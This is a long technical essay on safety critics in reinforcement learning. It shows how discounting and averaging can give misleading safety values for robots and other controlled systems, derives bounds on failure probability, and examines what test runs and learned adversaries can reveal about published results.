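The repair adds one input to a neural network. On a grid it adds a dimension, which is a serious burden because grid methods can handle only about six. Training requires no new data, because under a fixed policy y doesn't affect how the robot moves, so each recorded transition can be used with any y. Only future margins matter for a safety filter, so it can evaluate the critic at y = a, the highest possible margin.

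If the agent also uses the critic to choose actions, the best action may depend on y. In the three-state example, the gamble on 12 or 0 is worth 6 by itself and the alternative is worth 8, but the gamble is better once the agent has earned 6. In the corridor, once the robot has hit the wall, y = -0.5 and nothing it does can change its minimum margin, so all its actions have the same value, including those that hit the wall again. A designer who wants the robot to recover has to reset y.

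The repaired value is still an average, and like E[M], it is positive on the chain that ends up a centimetre over the line in nine runs out of ten. If y is instead a flag that is 1 once the robot has been in violation and 0 before that, the average of its final value is the failure probability. So et al. include such a flag in the state, along with the remaining cost budget, so that a robot that crashes and then reaches its goal doesn't count as a success.

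### Rao and colleagues' equations

In their October 2026 paper, Rao and colleagues define the safety value as the lowest margin along a deterministic trajectory, then use the averaged-target equation for random transitions, which puts an average inside the minimum. They also describe the largest safe set in two ways, first as the states from which some policy avoids failure forever whatever the disturbance, and then as the states where some policy has V ≥ 0 against every disturbance policy. The two descriptions agree in the deterministic theory, in the limit as γ approaches 1. In the second example, the robot has no choices and its starting state has a value of 0.2, so that state fits the second description. It doesn't fit the first, because the robot fails half the time.

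Their method trains the safety critic together with a joint critic Q, which combines the task reward r with safety:

Q = (1 - γ) min{r, g(s)} + γ min{r + E[V_Q(s')], safety value}

V_Q(s') is the value of the best next action against the worst disturbance. The safety value thus caps the reward the robot can expect. The policy follows Q, and the safety critic evaluates that policy. Rao and colleagues prove that, for a system with finitely many states, actions and disturbances, a policy that starts out safe in this sense stays safe throughout learning and approaches the best task performance a safe policy can achieve. The learning result requires bounded estimates, step sizes that shrink at suitable rates, and a safety critic that learns much faster than the joint critic.

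It also needs unbiased targets, meaning that the average of the learner's targets, given everything it has seen so far, must equal the exact update. A target built from a single sampled next state violates this whenever the next value can fall on both sides of g(s). In the first example, the two possible targets are 0.2 and -0.493, which average -0.1465, while the exact update is 0.2. The assumption holds if the next state is certain, if all possible next values lie on the same side of g(s), or if the learner computes the average from known probabilities. The neural version builds on soft actor-critic, which normally uses one recorded next state per target, so it probably learns something closer to the sampled-target critic.

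Even unbiased targets don't guarantee a sensible value. In the second example, the first move is certain, and at the wet patch no next value exceeds the current margin of 1. A single-sample target is therefore unbiased in every state, but the critic still converges to +0.2 at the start.

The joint critic takes a similar minimum, so it can have a similar bias. Rao and colleagues multiply all margins by a factor K, large enough that the cap doesn't bind on safe behaviour. For safe behaviour, this also removes the bias from the joint critic's targets. The safety critic's bias remains, because K multiplies both g(s) and the next values.

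The bias seems to be a smaller problem for the paper's safety result than it first appears. Moving the averages outside the minimum in both equations would make single samples unbiased. The proof relies on two bounds: an update of non-negative values at safe next states is non-negative, and the capped term never exceeds the cap. Both bounds hold for each next state separately, so they also hold after averaging. The safety critic would also be lower, which would make the paper's remaining assumption easier to satisfy.

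That assumption, which the shallow chain violated, is that every action that might leave the largest safe set has a clearly negative safety value. The appendix explains why the paper assumes this instead of proving it. A safe action leads only to states inside the set, where the values are already non-negative, so an update keeps the action's value non-negative. The value of a risky action depends on states outside the set, and nothing in the setup restricts the critic there. The appendix adds that the assumption is no stronger than necessary, since one suitable disturbance per action is enough.

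This is a good reason to need the assumption, but it doesn't show that a given system satisfies it. If the robot in the first example has a second action, staying at 0.2 forever, then the start belongs to the safe set and the original gamble might leave that set. The averaged-target critic assigns the gamble a value of +0.2, so the assumption fails, although it would hold with the sampled-target value of -0.1465. In the second example, the move towards the wet patch has a value of +0.2 under both equations, so the assumption fails for both.

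The assumption is most plausible when the disturbance fully determines the next state. The chosen disturbance is then certain to take the robot out of the safe set, so no lucky outcome at that step can raise the average. If chance also plays a part, the assumption requires a negative value even when the probability of exit is one in a million. Where the assumption holds, the critic's sign inside the safe set shows whether an action could take the robot out of it, which is a worst-case reading.

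Increasing K can't make the assumption true, because it multiplies every safety value without changing its sign, but making only the failure margins more negative can. If the margin at the wall in the second example is -1.5 instead of -0.5, the value at the wet patch becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × (-0.25) = -0.2375, and the value at the start becomes -0.233.

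## What does the discount factor hide about later failures?

A discounted critic can assign a positive value to a state from which failure is certain, if the failure comes late enough. This happens even when the system has no randomness and the critic satisfies its equation exactly, so averaging isn't the cause.

### Certain failure, far away

Suppose a robot's margin is 1 for n steps and -1 from then on. In the failed state V = -1, and one step earlier V = (1 - γ) + γ × (-1) = 1 - 2γ. Each further step back multiplies the distance from 1 by γ, so at the start

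V = 1 - 2γ^n

For every n, the failure probability is 1, and E[M] and W are both -1. But V is positive for n ≥ 69 if γ = 0.99, and for n ≥ 693 if γ = 0.999. If γ = 0.99 is the chance that the episode continues after each step, just over half of all episodes stop before step 69, while the margin is still 1.

Making failures deeper helps only a little. If the failed state has margin -b, then V = 1 - (1 + b)γ^n, and raising b from 1 to 99 moves the limit from 69 steps to 459. Even an imminent failure can leave V positive if it is shallow. If a robot is a metre clear now and certain to be a centimetre over the line at the next step, then V = 0.01 - 0.0099 = 0.0001.

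Even a safety filter that recomputes V at every step can detect a distant failure too late to avoid it. In the first example V turns negative 68 steps before the failure, which is enough if the robot can still turn back. But suppose the robot must choose between a bay, where it can stay at a margin of 0.9, and a one-way corridor with a margin of 1 that ends in a drop after 500 steps. The corridor's value is 1 - 2 × 0.99^500 = 0.987, so a robot that picks the highest value enters it. V turns negative 432 steps later, but the robot can't turn back in the corridor and so can't avoid the drop.

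### Noise that never stops

Now let the robot fail with probability ε = 0.001 at each step, moving from a margin of 1 to a permanent margin of -1. It will fail eventually, so E[M] = W = -1 and p = 0. Because the margins take only two values, V = 1 - 2E[γ^τ], and solving the equation gives

E[γ^τ] = γε/(1 - γ + γε)

With γ = 0.99 this is 0.090, so V = 0.82. Recomputing V doesn't help, because V stays at 0.82 until the step on which the robot fails.

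V is negative only if γε is greater than 1 - γ, which means γ > 1/(1 + ε), or about 0.999. The robot must be more likely to fail before the episode ends than to reach the end without failing. The table adds a second robot, which fails once in a million steps on average.

| γ | V, ε = 0.001 | V, ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.820 | 0.9998 |
| 0.9999 | -0.818 | 0.980 |
| 0.9999999 | -0.9998 | -0.818 |
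| Limit as γ approaches 1 | -1 | -1 |

Some training schedules raise γ gradually towards 1, as Hsu and colleagues do when training a critic for reaching a target safely. Without noise, this schedule corrects the critic's errors, because the value of a robot that fails after n steps has the right sign once γ exceeds 2^(-1/n), and a robot that never fails keeps its positive value. With persistent noise, every robot's value turns negative as γ approaches 1, even if the robot fails only once in a billion steps. The final γ therefore sets a tolerated failure rate of about 1 - γ per step, even if the designer didn't intend to set one.

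V can also keep the wrong sign for many sweeps after the designer raises γ. Suppose the critic for the first robot has converged at γ = 0.99 and the designer then switches to 0.9999. Each sweep multiplies the remaining error by γ(1 - ε) = 0.9989, so V falls from 0.82 towards -0.818 but doesn't cross zero until sweep 631. If training stops before then, V still has the wrong sign despite the higher γ.

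Over an infinite horizon, E[M] and W are equal in any finite chain that keeps returning to all its states. With probability 1, a run eventually visits the state with the lowest margin, so M equals that margin, and no disturbance can produce a lower one. A robot that hits the wall once in a thousand steps and drives on therefore has the same E[M] and W as one that hits it every other step.

Both critics also converge to this number as γ approaches 1. In the limit, each equation implies V(s) ≤ E[V(s')]. At the state with the highest value, the average next value can't be higher, so every possible next state must have the same value. Repeating this argument along the chain shows that V is the same everywhere. V can't exceed the lowest margin, because V ≤ g, and it can't be below E[M], which equals the lowest margin. The averaging error from the wet patch therefore disappears in such a chain,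 but a robot that fails within seconds also gets the same value as one that fails within years. Rao and colleagues define a policy's safe set through the limit of V, which for the same reason excludes any robot with a persistent risk of failure, however small.

Discounting models a mission accurately if the mission stops with probability 1 - γ at each step. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) uses a discounted value of this kind, the probability that no violation occurs before the random stop. But few missions have random lengths, and the discounted failure probability can differ from the probability of failing within a fixed number of steps. The difference is small for the noisy robot, which has a 0.095 probability of failing within 100 steps and a discounted failure probability of 0.090 at γ = 0.99. For a system that is certain to fail at step 100,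 the same two probabilities are 1 and 0.37.

### From a value to a failure probability

A discounted value still puts an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps, even when g takes many values. This bound holds for both the sampled-target and the averaged-target critic under a fixed policy.

Let U = a - V, the distance of the critic's value from the highest possible margin. Since g(s) ≤ a, and since a minimum is at most either of its two terms, both equations give

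V(s) ≤ (1 - γ)a + γE[V(s')]

Subtracting both sides from a gives U(s) ≥ γE[U(s')], or

E[U(s')] ≤ U(s)/γ

So U can grow on average by at most a factor of 1/γ per step, and multiplying by γ^t removes this growth. U is also never negative, because V never exceeds a. Therefore γ^t U(s(t)) is a non-negative supermartingale, which means that its average next value, given everything so far, is never above its present value.

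A gambler in such a game can't profit on average by choosing when to stop. Stop the sequence at the first failure, or at step N if no failure has come by then. Its average at that point is at most its starting value, a - V. If every failed state has g ≤ -δ, then V ≤ -δ there as well, so U is at least a + δ at the moment of failure. Runs that haven't failed contribute at least zero. Letting N grow without limit gives

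E[γ^τ] ≤ (a - V)/(a + δ)

A run that fails within N steps has γ^τ ≥ γ^N, so the same argument also gives

P(τ ≤ N) ≤ γ^(-N) × (a - V)/(a + δ)

The first bound has the same form as the earlier upper bound on q from the expected margin, with V replacing E[M] and the discounted failure probability replacing q. Two-valued margins attain it.

For the noisy robot, a = δ = 1 and (a - V)/(a + δ) = 0.090. At N = 100, the factor γ^(-N) is 2.73, so the bound is 0.246, while the true failure probability is 0.095. From N = 240 onwards, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. At N = 1,000, it is over 2,000, while the true probability is 0.63.

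A different γ wouldn't help much. For N = 100 the best choice is about 0.991, which lowers the bound to 0.245, and for N = 1,000 no γ below 1 brings the bound below 1. The bound is loose because it must allow for the worst possible timing. The critic would also give a value of 0.82 if all the risk fell on step 100, and the failure probability would then be 0.246. The noisy robot spreads its risk over time, but we can't tell that from V alone.

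Verification researchers use similar inequalities, usually with functions built for the purpose. One condition in Xue drops the factor 1/γ and requires a non-negative function that doesn't rise on average in safe states and is at least 1 in failed ones. The function's starting value is then an upper bound on the probability of ever failing. Xue proves that for any true bound there is a function that certifies it. U/(a + δ) meets this condition as γ approaches 1, but with graded margins it can be far larger than the failure probability.

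*Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) instead gives an upper bound on the probability of staying safe for N steps. It requires the function's average next value to be at least α times its present value plus a constant β. For the noisy robot, take a function that is 0 before failure and 1 after it, with α = 0.999 and β = 0.001. The theorem then bounds the safety probability over 100 steps at 0.999^100, about 0.905, which is the exact probability. The bound can be exact because α and β are both adjustable, whereas a trained critic's γ is already fixed.

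To guarantee a failure probability of at most α within N steps from V alone, one needs

V ≥ a - α(a + δ)γ^N

With α = 0.1, a = δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, V must be at least 0.927 for 100 steps and 0.9987 for 500. Since V never exceeds g, a robot that always keeps a margin of 0.5 can't meet either threshold. Clipping large margins before training helps in part by lowering a. If every margin above 0.5 counts as 0.5, the same robot has V = a, and the bound on its failure probability is zero.

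### Errors in a learned critic

A neural network gives an estimate of V. If the estimate is at most e too high at the starting state, the bound becomes

P(τ ≤ N) ≤ γ^(-N) × (a - estimate + e)/(a + δ)

An error of 0.05 raises the noisy robot's bound at N = 100 from 0.246 to 0.314. The error's contribution to the bound grows with N and reaches 1 at about 367 steps. Beyond that, the bound is uninformative even if the network outputs the highest possible value.

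The size of e is hard to establish. Akametalu and colleagues cite a standard result for contractions: if one update changes a guess by at most r in any state, the guess is within r/(1 - γ) of the exact solution. They use it to choose a good starting guess, but it also bounds the error of a finished critic. With r = 0.001, the error is at most 0.1 for γ = 0.99. For γ = 0.9999 the bound is 10, five times the full range of the noisy robot's margins. Raising γ therefore reduces the error from discounting but makes a large e harder to rule out. Also, r must cover the largest change over all states, while a test on sampled states only measures the changes at those states.

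### A guaranteed number of steps

For the worst case, the critic takes the lowest next value over all allowed disturbances:

V(s) = (1 - γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), min V(s')}

The inequality for U then holds on every run and not just on average, so U can grow by at most a factor of 1/γ per step whatever the disturbances do. It starts at a - V and must reach a + δ before the robot can fail. Therefore

τ ≥ ln((a + δ)/(a - V))/ln(1/γ)

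No allowed sequence of disturbances can cause a failure before this step. For the certain failure after n steps, a - V is 2γ^n and a + δ is 2, so the formula gives exactly n, and no better guarantee is possible from V, γ, a and δ alone.

With γ = 0.99 and a = δ = 1, a worst-case value of V = 0 guarantees only that the first 68 steps are free of failure. If failures can be arbitrarily shallow, δ must be zero, and V = 0 doesn't guarantee that even the next step is free of failure.

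If the critic's value may be up to e too high, the guarantee must use a - V + e instead of a - V. For a failure at step 100, the exact value is 0.268, and allowing for an error of 0.05 reduces the guarantee from 100 steps to 94. The loss is larger for later failures. For a failure at step 500, the same allowance reduces the guarantee from 500 steps to 344, and with it the guarantee can't exceed 368 steps, whatever the value.

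### Discounting the shortfall

In discrete time and without disturbances, the value that Akametalu and colleagues get by discounting each margin's shortfall is

Z = a + min over t of γ^t (g(s(t)) - a)

For the certain failure after n steps, Z is again 1 - 2γ^n. In general, Z is at least as high as D, because Z assigns the full margin a to an episode that stops early, whereas D assigns it the present margin. For the earlier robot that moves through margins of 1, 0.4 and -0.5, with γ = 0.9, Z is -0.215, D is -0.269 and the true minimum is -0.5.

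The paper acknowledges that the zero level of Z misses some unsafe states, so it uses a higher threshold, a(1 - γ^N) in the present notation. A state above this threshold is safe if the run comes closest to failure within N steps. Setting δ = 0 in the guaranteed number of steps gives the same threshold. In the paper's first experiment, a point with limited acceleration has to stay inside a box of positions and speeds, and the paper assumes that the point comes closest to the edge within two units of time. The thresholds are then 18% and 33% of the highest margin for discount rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and the lower rate gives the tighter approximation.

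A time limit of this kind is plausible for a vehicle that either brakes in time or doesn't. No such limit exists for a robot with persistent noise, because it can fail at any step. The threshold then rises to *a*, and no state is above it.

### Discounting a success

Hsu and colleagues train a critic to predict whether a target can be reached without failing first, and their discount errs towards predicting that it can't. In their convention, a value of zero or less predicts success. Each state has one score that is positive outside the target and another that is positive in failure. If the episode stops, the value is the larger of the two scores, so stopping outside the target counts as not succeeding.

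Suppose a robot stays safe and reaches its target after n steps, with a target score of 1 on the way and both scores at -1 on arrival. Its value is 1 - 2γ^n, the same formula as before, but a positive value now means failure instead of safety. With γ = 0.99 and n = 69 the value is positive, so the critic predicts failure for a robot that is certain to succeed. Both equations mix in a present score that is at least as high as the true value, which makes the safety critic too optimistic and this critic too pessimistic. As γ rises, the predicted success region grows towards the true one, while a safety critic's predicted safe region shrinks.

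The guarantee covers exact solutions of deterministic systems. Hsu and colleagues compared trained networks' predictions with simulated runs of the learned policy and found false-success rates of 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars, 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for an attacker-defender game. These errors must come from learning, because the dynamics were deterministic and discounting could only cause false predictions of failure.

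Random transitions can break the guarantee even without learning errors. Suppose the robot starts with a target score of 1. With probability 0.1 it reaches the target, where both scores are -1, and otherwise it crashes a centimetre short, where both are 0.01. The averaged value is 0.01 + 0.99 × (-0.1 + 0.009) = -0.080, which predicts success even though the robot crashes with probability 0.9.

The certificate of Pan and colleagues covers random transitions, but they write that tuning γ alone can't eliminate the loss that discounting causes on long tasks. Xue proves that the discounted probability of a safe arrival approaches the true probability as γ approaches 1. Both are right, because how close γ must be to 1 depends on the state, and no fixed γ below 1 is close enough for tasks of every length.

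*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a similar value, which gives a reward of γ^T for a first safe arrival at step T. For a fixed policy, this value is positive in exactly the same states as the undiscounted value, so discounting never makes a possible success look impossible. However, a positive value may represent only a one-in-a-million chance of success.

### Operators that keep the sign

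Two papers from 2026 keep the discount but prevent it from changing the sign. El-Hajj and colleagues multiply the margin itself by γ^t, so their value is the lowest discounted margin along the run. A negative margin stays negative however small γ^t becomes. For the certain failure, the value is -γ^n.

Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, replace the minimum with a sum of costs, the form that standard reinforcement learning uses. The cost is zero outside a given set of states and negative inside it, so the total is negative exactly when the system can enter the set before the end. They prove this for a continuous-time system that tries to reach the set, and add that the case of avoiding it is analogous.

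The table applies these schemes to margins of 1 and -1 over an infinite horizon, with γ = 0.99. The sum assigns -1 to each failed step. The last column averages over next states, which the deterministic theory in the two 2026 papers does not cover.

| Scheme | Never fails | Fails at step 500 | Noisy robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard discount | 1 | 0.987 | 0.820 |
| Akametalu and colleagues | 1 | 0.987 | 0.820 |
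| El-Hajj and colleagues | 0 | -0.0066 | -0.090 |
| Solanki and colleagues | 0 | -0.66 | -9.0 |
| No discount | 1 | -1 | -1 |

The sign-preserving schemes remove the time error from the exact solution, but this may not help a network much. In all four discounted schemes, the value for a failure at step 500 differs from the value for no failure by only γ^500, or 0.66%, of the full range. A network's error can easily hide a difference that small.

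The advantage is larger with graded margins. Under the standard discount, a robot that always keeps a margin of 0.05 has a lower value than one that is certain to fail at step 500. Under the scheme of El-Hajj and colleagues, the failing robot has a negative value and the safe one has value 0, because a discounted positive margin shrinks toward 0 over an infinite horizon. The test for failure must therefore be V < 0, not V ≤ 0, and the value no longer shows how much clearance a safe robot has.

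This loss of clearance has a useful side effect when outcomes are random. The robot that ends up a centimetre over the line nine times out of ten had a positive value under the standard discount. If we average the scheme of El-Hajj and colleagues over next states, the good runs contribute zero and the robot's value is 0.99 × 0.9 × (-0.01) = -0.0089. But the battery that catches fire once in a hundred runs also gets a negative value, -1.98. Over an infinite horizon, the sign shows only whether failure has positive probability, and the size depends on the probability, depth and delay of failure together.

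### Learning without a discount

*Contract2Reach* (2026) argues that discounted methods learn a value different from the original. It starts from the undiscounted continuous-time equation and obtains a contraction by dividing time into slices and solving a separate fixed-point problem in each. The solution converges to the original value, so a late failure counts in full. However, the method approximates the deterministic reachability value, not a failure probability.

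A fixed horizon also makes the discount unnecessary, because the value at the last step is known and each earlier value depends only on the next one. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses a bounded horizon for this reason and trains against adversarial disturbances. It includes an optional discount, which gives denser feedback and rewards reaching a goal earlier. This discount multiplies the margin directly, so it doesn't change the margin's sign.

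*Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) argues that, for random systems, finite horizons matter more in practice than infinite ones because most real systems operate within time limits. *RECREG* (2026) learns the probability of failure over a finite horizon. It uses a separate function for each step, whose target is the larger of the present cost and the next function's value. If a violation has a cost of 1 and anything else has a cost of 0, the first function is the probability of failing within the horizon under a backup policy. The method allows an action if this probability is below a chosen level.

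For the noisy robot, exact functions of this kind would give failure probabilities of 0.095 over 100 steps and 0.63 over 1,000, so this approach removes the time error within the horizon and also handles randomness. There is more to learn, because the probability depends on the number of steps left. The approach also ignores any failure after the horizon, even one step after. A failure that is certain to happen at step 100 has probability 1 over a horizon of 100 steps but 0 over a horizon of 99. A robot entering the one-way corridor therefore gets no warning unless the horizon is at least 500 steps.

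## What can experiments reveal about each of the three quantities?

Test runs can put an upper limit on the failure probability q. They reveal much less about the expected margin, unless we know how negative the margin can get. They can show that the worst-case margin W is negative, but never that it is zero or positive.

### After a series of clean runs

Suppose an engineer runs a robot n times, independently and under the same conditions, and sees no failure. If each run fails with probability q, the probability of this result is (1 - q)^n. The 95% upper limit on q is the value at which that probability drops to 5%, which is about 3/n. So 1,500 clean runs give a limit of 0.2%, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million clean runs. The engineer can still calculate a limit after a few failures. It is about 4.7/n after one failure and 7.8/n after three. These limits apply only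 to runs of the tested length, since a longer run has more time to fail.

The expected margin is harder to estimate. For the battery that catches fire in 1% of runs, 100 runs can easily include no fires and give an average margin of +1, when the true mean is -1.01. It takes about 1,600 runs before the true mean lies two standard errors below zero.

If the engineer knows how negative the margin would be in a fire, clean runs can put a lower limit on the expected margin. The battery's margin is 1 without a fire and -200 with one, so if a fire has probability q, E[M] = 1 - 201q. After 100 clean runs, q could still be 3%, and E[M] could be as low as about -5. After about 600 clean runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that E[M] is positive. If failures could be arbitrarily deep, no number of clean runs would give a lower limit on E[M].

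The lowest margin observed so far is only an upper bound on the worst-case margin W. If a failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each run, the probability that it never occurs in 1,500 independent runs is 0.86. More runs can lower the bound, but they can't show that it equals W.

### When margins tell more than failures

Experiments can also distinguish policies more easily by expected margin than by safety probability. Suppose two policies have normally distributed minimum margins with a standard deviation of 0.1, and means of 0.3 and 0.2. Their failure probabilities are 0.13% and 2.3%. After 20 runs of each, the true difference between the means is about three standard errors, so the average margin will nearly always identify the better policy. Counting failures usually won't, because with probability 0.61 neither policy fails.

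This works because the two distributions have the same shape. If one policy also had a rare, severe failure, 20 runs would probably not include it, and the engineer might confidently choose the wrong policy.

Something similar may happen in training. Pan and colleagues got much higher success rates from a graded signal than from a binary one. But Ganai and colleagues (2023) point out that the lowest margin of a run is a fairly poor graded signal, because it doesn't change when a policy becomes safer everywhere except at the worst moment. So their cost critic adds up violations instead.

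### Eleven simulated robots under attack

Rao and colleagues tested their joint critic on 11 simulated tasks. In three of them, a robot must stay upright, and in the other eight it must also obey a speed limit. They trained five policies per task from different random seeds and ran each policy 300 times, while a learned adversary pushed the robot's torso. The average number of time steps in violation per run was 0.00 on seven tasks, and the highest was 0.03, on a one-legged hopper.

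This measures the average number of violating steps per run, which can be far higher than the share of runs that fail. One baseline, which penalises expected cost, averaged 152.87 violating steps per run across five policies on a task with a speed limit. The reported standard deviation is 341.14, and the five policies' averages can only vary that much if one policy accounts for almost all the violations. That policy must have broken the limit on about 760 steps per run. If the other four never broke it, only a fifth of all runs failed.

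The same arithmetic makes the hopper result, 0.03 ± 0.08, less reassuring. Costs are whole numbers, so the standard deviation across individual runs would be at least about 0.16. The 0.08 is therefore probably the spread between the five policies' averages. This reading also fits a baseline on the pole-balancing task, whose cost of 0.60 ± 0.55 is exactly what five policies give if three always fail and two never do. Even allowing for rounding, one hopper policy must then account for nearly all the cost, with an average of about 0.17. A fall ends the episode in this task, so that policy fell in about one run in six, while the other four hardly ever fell.

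The 1,500 runs therefore count as 300 tests of each of five policies, not 1,500 tests of one. If all 300 runs of a policy are clean, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability is 1%, rather than the 0.2% that 1,500 clean runs would give. For someone who plans to train a new policy with the same method, the sample size is closer to five. Even if all five policies were good, the 95% upper limit on the share of training runs that produce a bad policy would be 45%. A reported average cost of 0.00 also doesn't show that every run was clean, because up to seven violating steps in 1,500 runs would round to 0.00.

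The choice of settings weakens the evidence a little more. Rao and colleagues chose the largest margin scale K that caused no violations or instability. They also limited the strength of the pushes, because stronger ones led to many violations for every algorithm. Suppose an engineer tries ten settings, each with a true failure probability of 0.2%, and reports the one with the fewest failures. Each setting has a 5% chance of getting through 1,500 runs without a failure, but the chance that at least one does is 40%. If the reported runs were also used to choose the settings, new runs with the chosen settings would remove this problem.

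The method still compares well with its competitors. On a two-legged walker with a speed limit, for example, its average cost was 0.01, compared with 0.35 for a conventional safety filter and between 0.22 and 1.56 for the other baselines. It also earned the highest reward on that task.

### What a learned adversary measures

The failure rate under a learned adversary depends on how good the adversary is and on the robot's learned predictions of the adversary's behavior. It therefore measures neither the natural failure probability nor the worst case.

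The failure rate under an adversary can be lower or higher than q. One adversary always pushes a robot to the left, so the robot learns to lean against the push. The failure rate in the tests is 0. Outside the tests, a push to the right comes once in 50 runs and knocks the robot over, so q is 2% and W is negative. A better adversary might find a push that topples the robot every time but occurs naturally in only one run in a million. The failure rate in the tests is then 100%, although q is 0.0001%.

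In Rao and colleagues' tests, the adversary observes the controller's action before pushing the robot, and its goal may be either to make the robot unsafe or just to stop its progress. An adversary that only slows the robot can fail to expose a dangerous weakness. The baselines were also trained against adversaries, so a policy's good results may be partly due to a weak adversary.

If an adversary makes a policy fail with a push within the allowed limits, this proves that W is negative for that policy. The rate of such failures is also a lower bound on the highest failure probability that any allowed adversary could cause. An engineer can raise this bound by freezing the policy and training several new adversaries against it, but even if none of them causes a failure, another allowed adversary might.

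Estimating q requires drawing pushes from the distribution the robot will meet in use. This usually means a second set of tests, because random pushes rarely find the worst case and an adversary's pushes don't follow that distribution.

### A pond with known probabilities

In their 2019 paper, Chapman and colleagues compared average and near-worst outcomes for the same stormwater pond. The pond overflows at five feet, so its margin is five feet minus the water level. Each simulated storm lasts four hours, divided into 48 steps, and the runoff at each step takes one of ten values with fixed probabilities. Leaving the valve open is obviously the best policy, so they could check their calculations against 100,000 simulated runs for each starting level and each risk setting α.

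From these runs they estimated the conditional value-at-risk of the overflow. At α = 0.999 it is almost the expected margin with its sign flipped, and at α = 0.001 it is the average over the worst 100 runs. They conclude that the pond is probably too small, because even if it starts empty, the conditional value-at-risk is at least a quarter of a foot at most settings of α.

The published runoff probabilities are enough to estimate the other quantities. Starting from an empty pond, the expected margin is about -0.2 feet and the failure probability is about 95%. W is also negative, so the pond is unsafe by all three measures. The expected margin and the failure probability agree here because the final level is the result of 48 small, independent contributions. It is rarely more than a few inches from its average, and no rare catastrophe distorts the mean.

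The near-worst case is still far from the worst case. The worst 100 runs from an empty pond overflow by about 0.6 feet on average. If the heaviest runoff came at every step, the water would rise to about 7.2 feet, an overflow of 2.2 feet, but the simulation caps the level at 6.5 feet, so W is -1.5. The probability of the heaviest runoff at every step is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so 100,000 random runs will almost certainly miss it. A single run with that sequence finds the worst case, because more rain practically always means more water at the end. This shortcut isn't available for a walking robot, because nobody knows in advance which sequence of pushes is worst.

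The computed and simulated values were similar except near the smallest settings of α, where they differed by up to a factor of about 20. The method replaces the maximum overflow with a sum of exponentials, so a factor of 20 corresponds to only about 0.3 feet of water. That is still more than the expected overflow from an empty pond, and it occurs at the settings that matter most for rare events.

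More simulation can't correct the runoff probabilities, which Chapman and colleagues fitted to the mean, variance and skewness of earlier simulated storms. The fit gives the heaviest runoff a probability of 12% and the four values just below it 0.01% each, a pattern that real storms are unlikely to match. They argue in their 2021 paper that simulators or sensor data can often supply such probabilities. That seems fair for the average, but the tail depends much more on the fit.

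### Predicted and true probabilities

The most direct comparison of a learned prediction with a true probability is the FrozenLake test by Pan and colleagues. Compensating for the discount brought the binary equation's estimates closer to the truth, which is good evidence that discounting was a main source of the error. It is weaker evidence about their simulated robots, which learned from the graded equation instead. Two of the robot tasks had 10% Gaussian noise on the actions, but Pan and colleagues report only success rates for them, with no matching critic predictions to compare.

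Success rates averaged over many starting states can't test a critic's predictions for individual states. Pan and colleagues report rates of 78% and 89% on two tasks without noise. If the policy is deterministic too, each starting state either always succeeds or always fails, so the 78% is the share of starting states that succeed. A critic that predicted 78% for every state would match the overall rate but be wrong about each state. To check a prediction for one state, the tester has to restart the system from that state many times.

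### A simple test of the critic

A search found no published study that plots a safety critic's value against the failure rate from the same states under controlled noise. Rao and colleagues come close on the pole-balancing task. They show the region where the learned value is positive expanding during training, but they compare that region with the boundary of the allowed positions, not with measured failures. Their exact test, a mass that accelerates and brakes along a line, has no randomness, so the expected margin and W are equal and q is either 0 or 1.

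The simplest test needs only a chain that starts at a margin of 1, moves once, and stays where it lands. The final margin is 1 with probability 1 - q and -δ with probability q. The tester chooses q and the depth δ, trains a critic on sampled transitions, and counts failures in a separate set of runs. With γ = 0.99, an exact critic gives V = 1 - 0.99q(1 + δ):

| Failure probability q | V, δ = 0.01 | V, δ = 1 | V, δ = 200 |
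|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.980 | -0.990 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.010 | -98.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | -0.782 | -178 |

If V measured only the failure probability, the three columns would be identical. If V were a worst-case margin, it would depend on δ but not on q, provided q is above zero. With 10,000 runs per setting, the standard error of the measured failure rate is at most half a percentage point, so it would not be hard to rule out either possibility.

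This chain gives the same value whether the critic averages before or after taking the minimum. The tester can distinguish the two orders with the robot that starts at a margin of 0.2 and then either swings out or skids into the wall. The learned value should be about 0.2 if the critic averages first, and about -0.15 if it takes the minimum first.

The same design would work on a simulated robot. The tester fixes a policy, trains a critic for it at each of several noise levels, and runs the robot 1,000 times from each of 100 states at each level. The tester records the lowest margin in each run and the time of the first failure, if any. From these, the tester can calculate the failure rate, average lowest margin and discounted failure probability for each state, and plot V against all three. The standard error of each failure rate would be at most 1.6 percentage points, which is too large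 for states with a failure probability of 0.1% but small enough to find a state where V is positive and the robot fails half the time.
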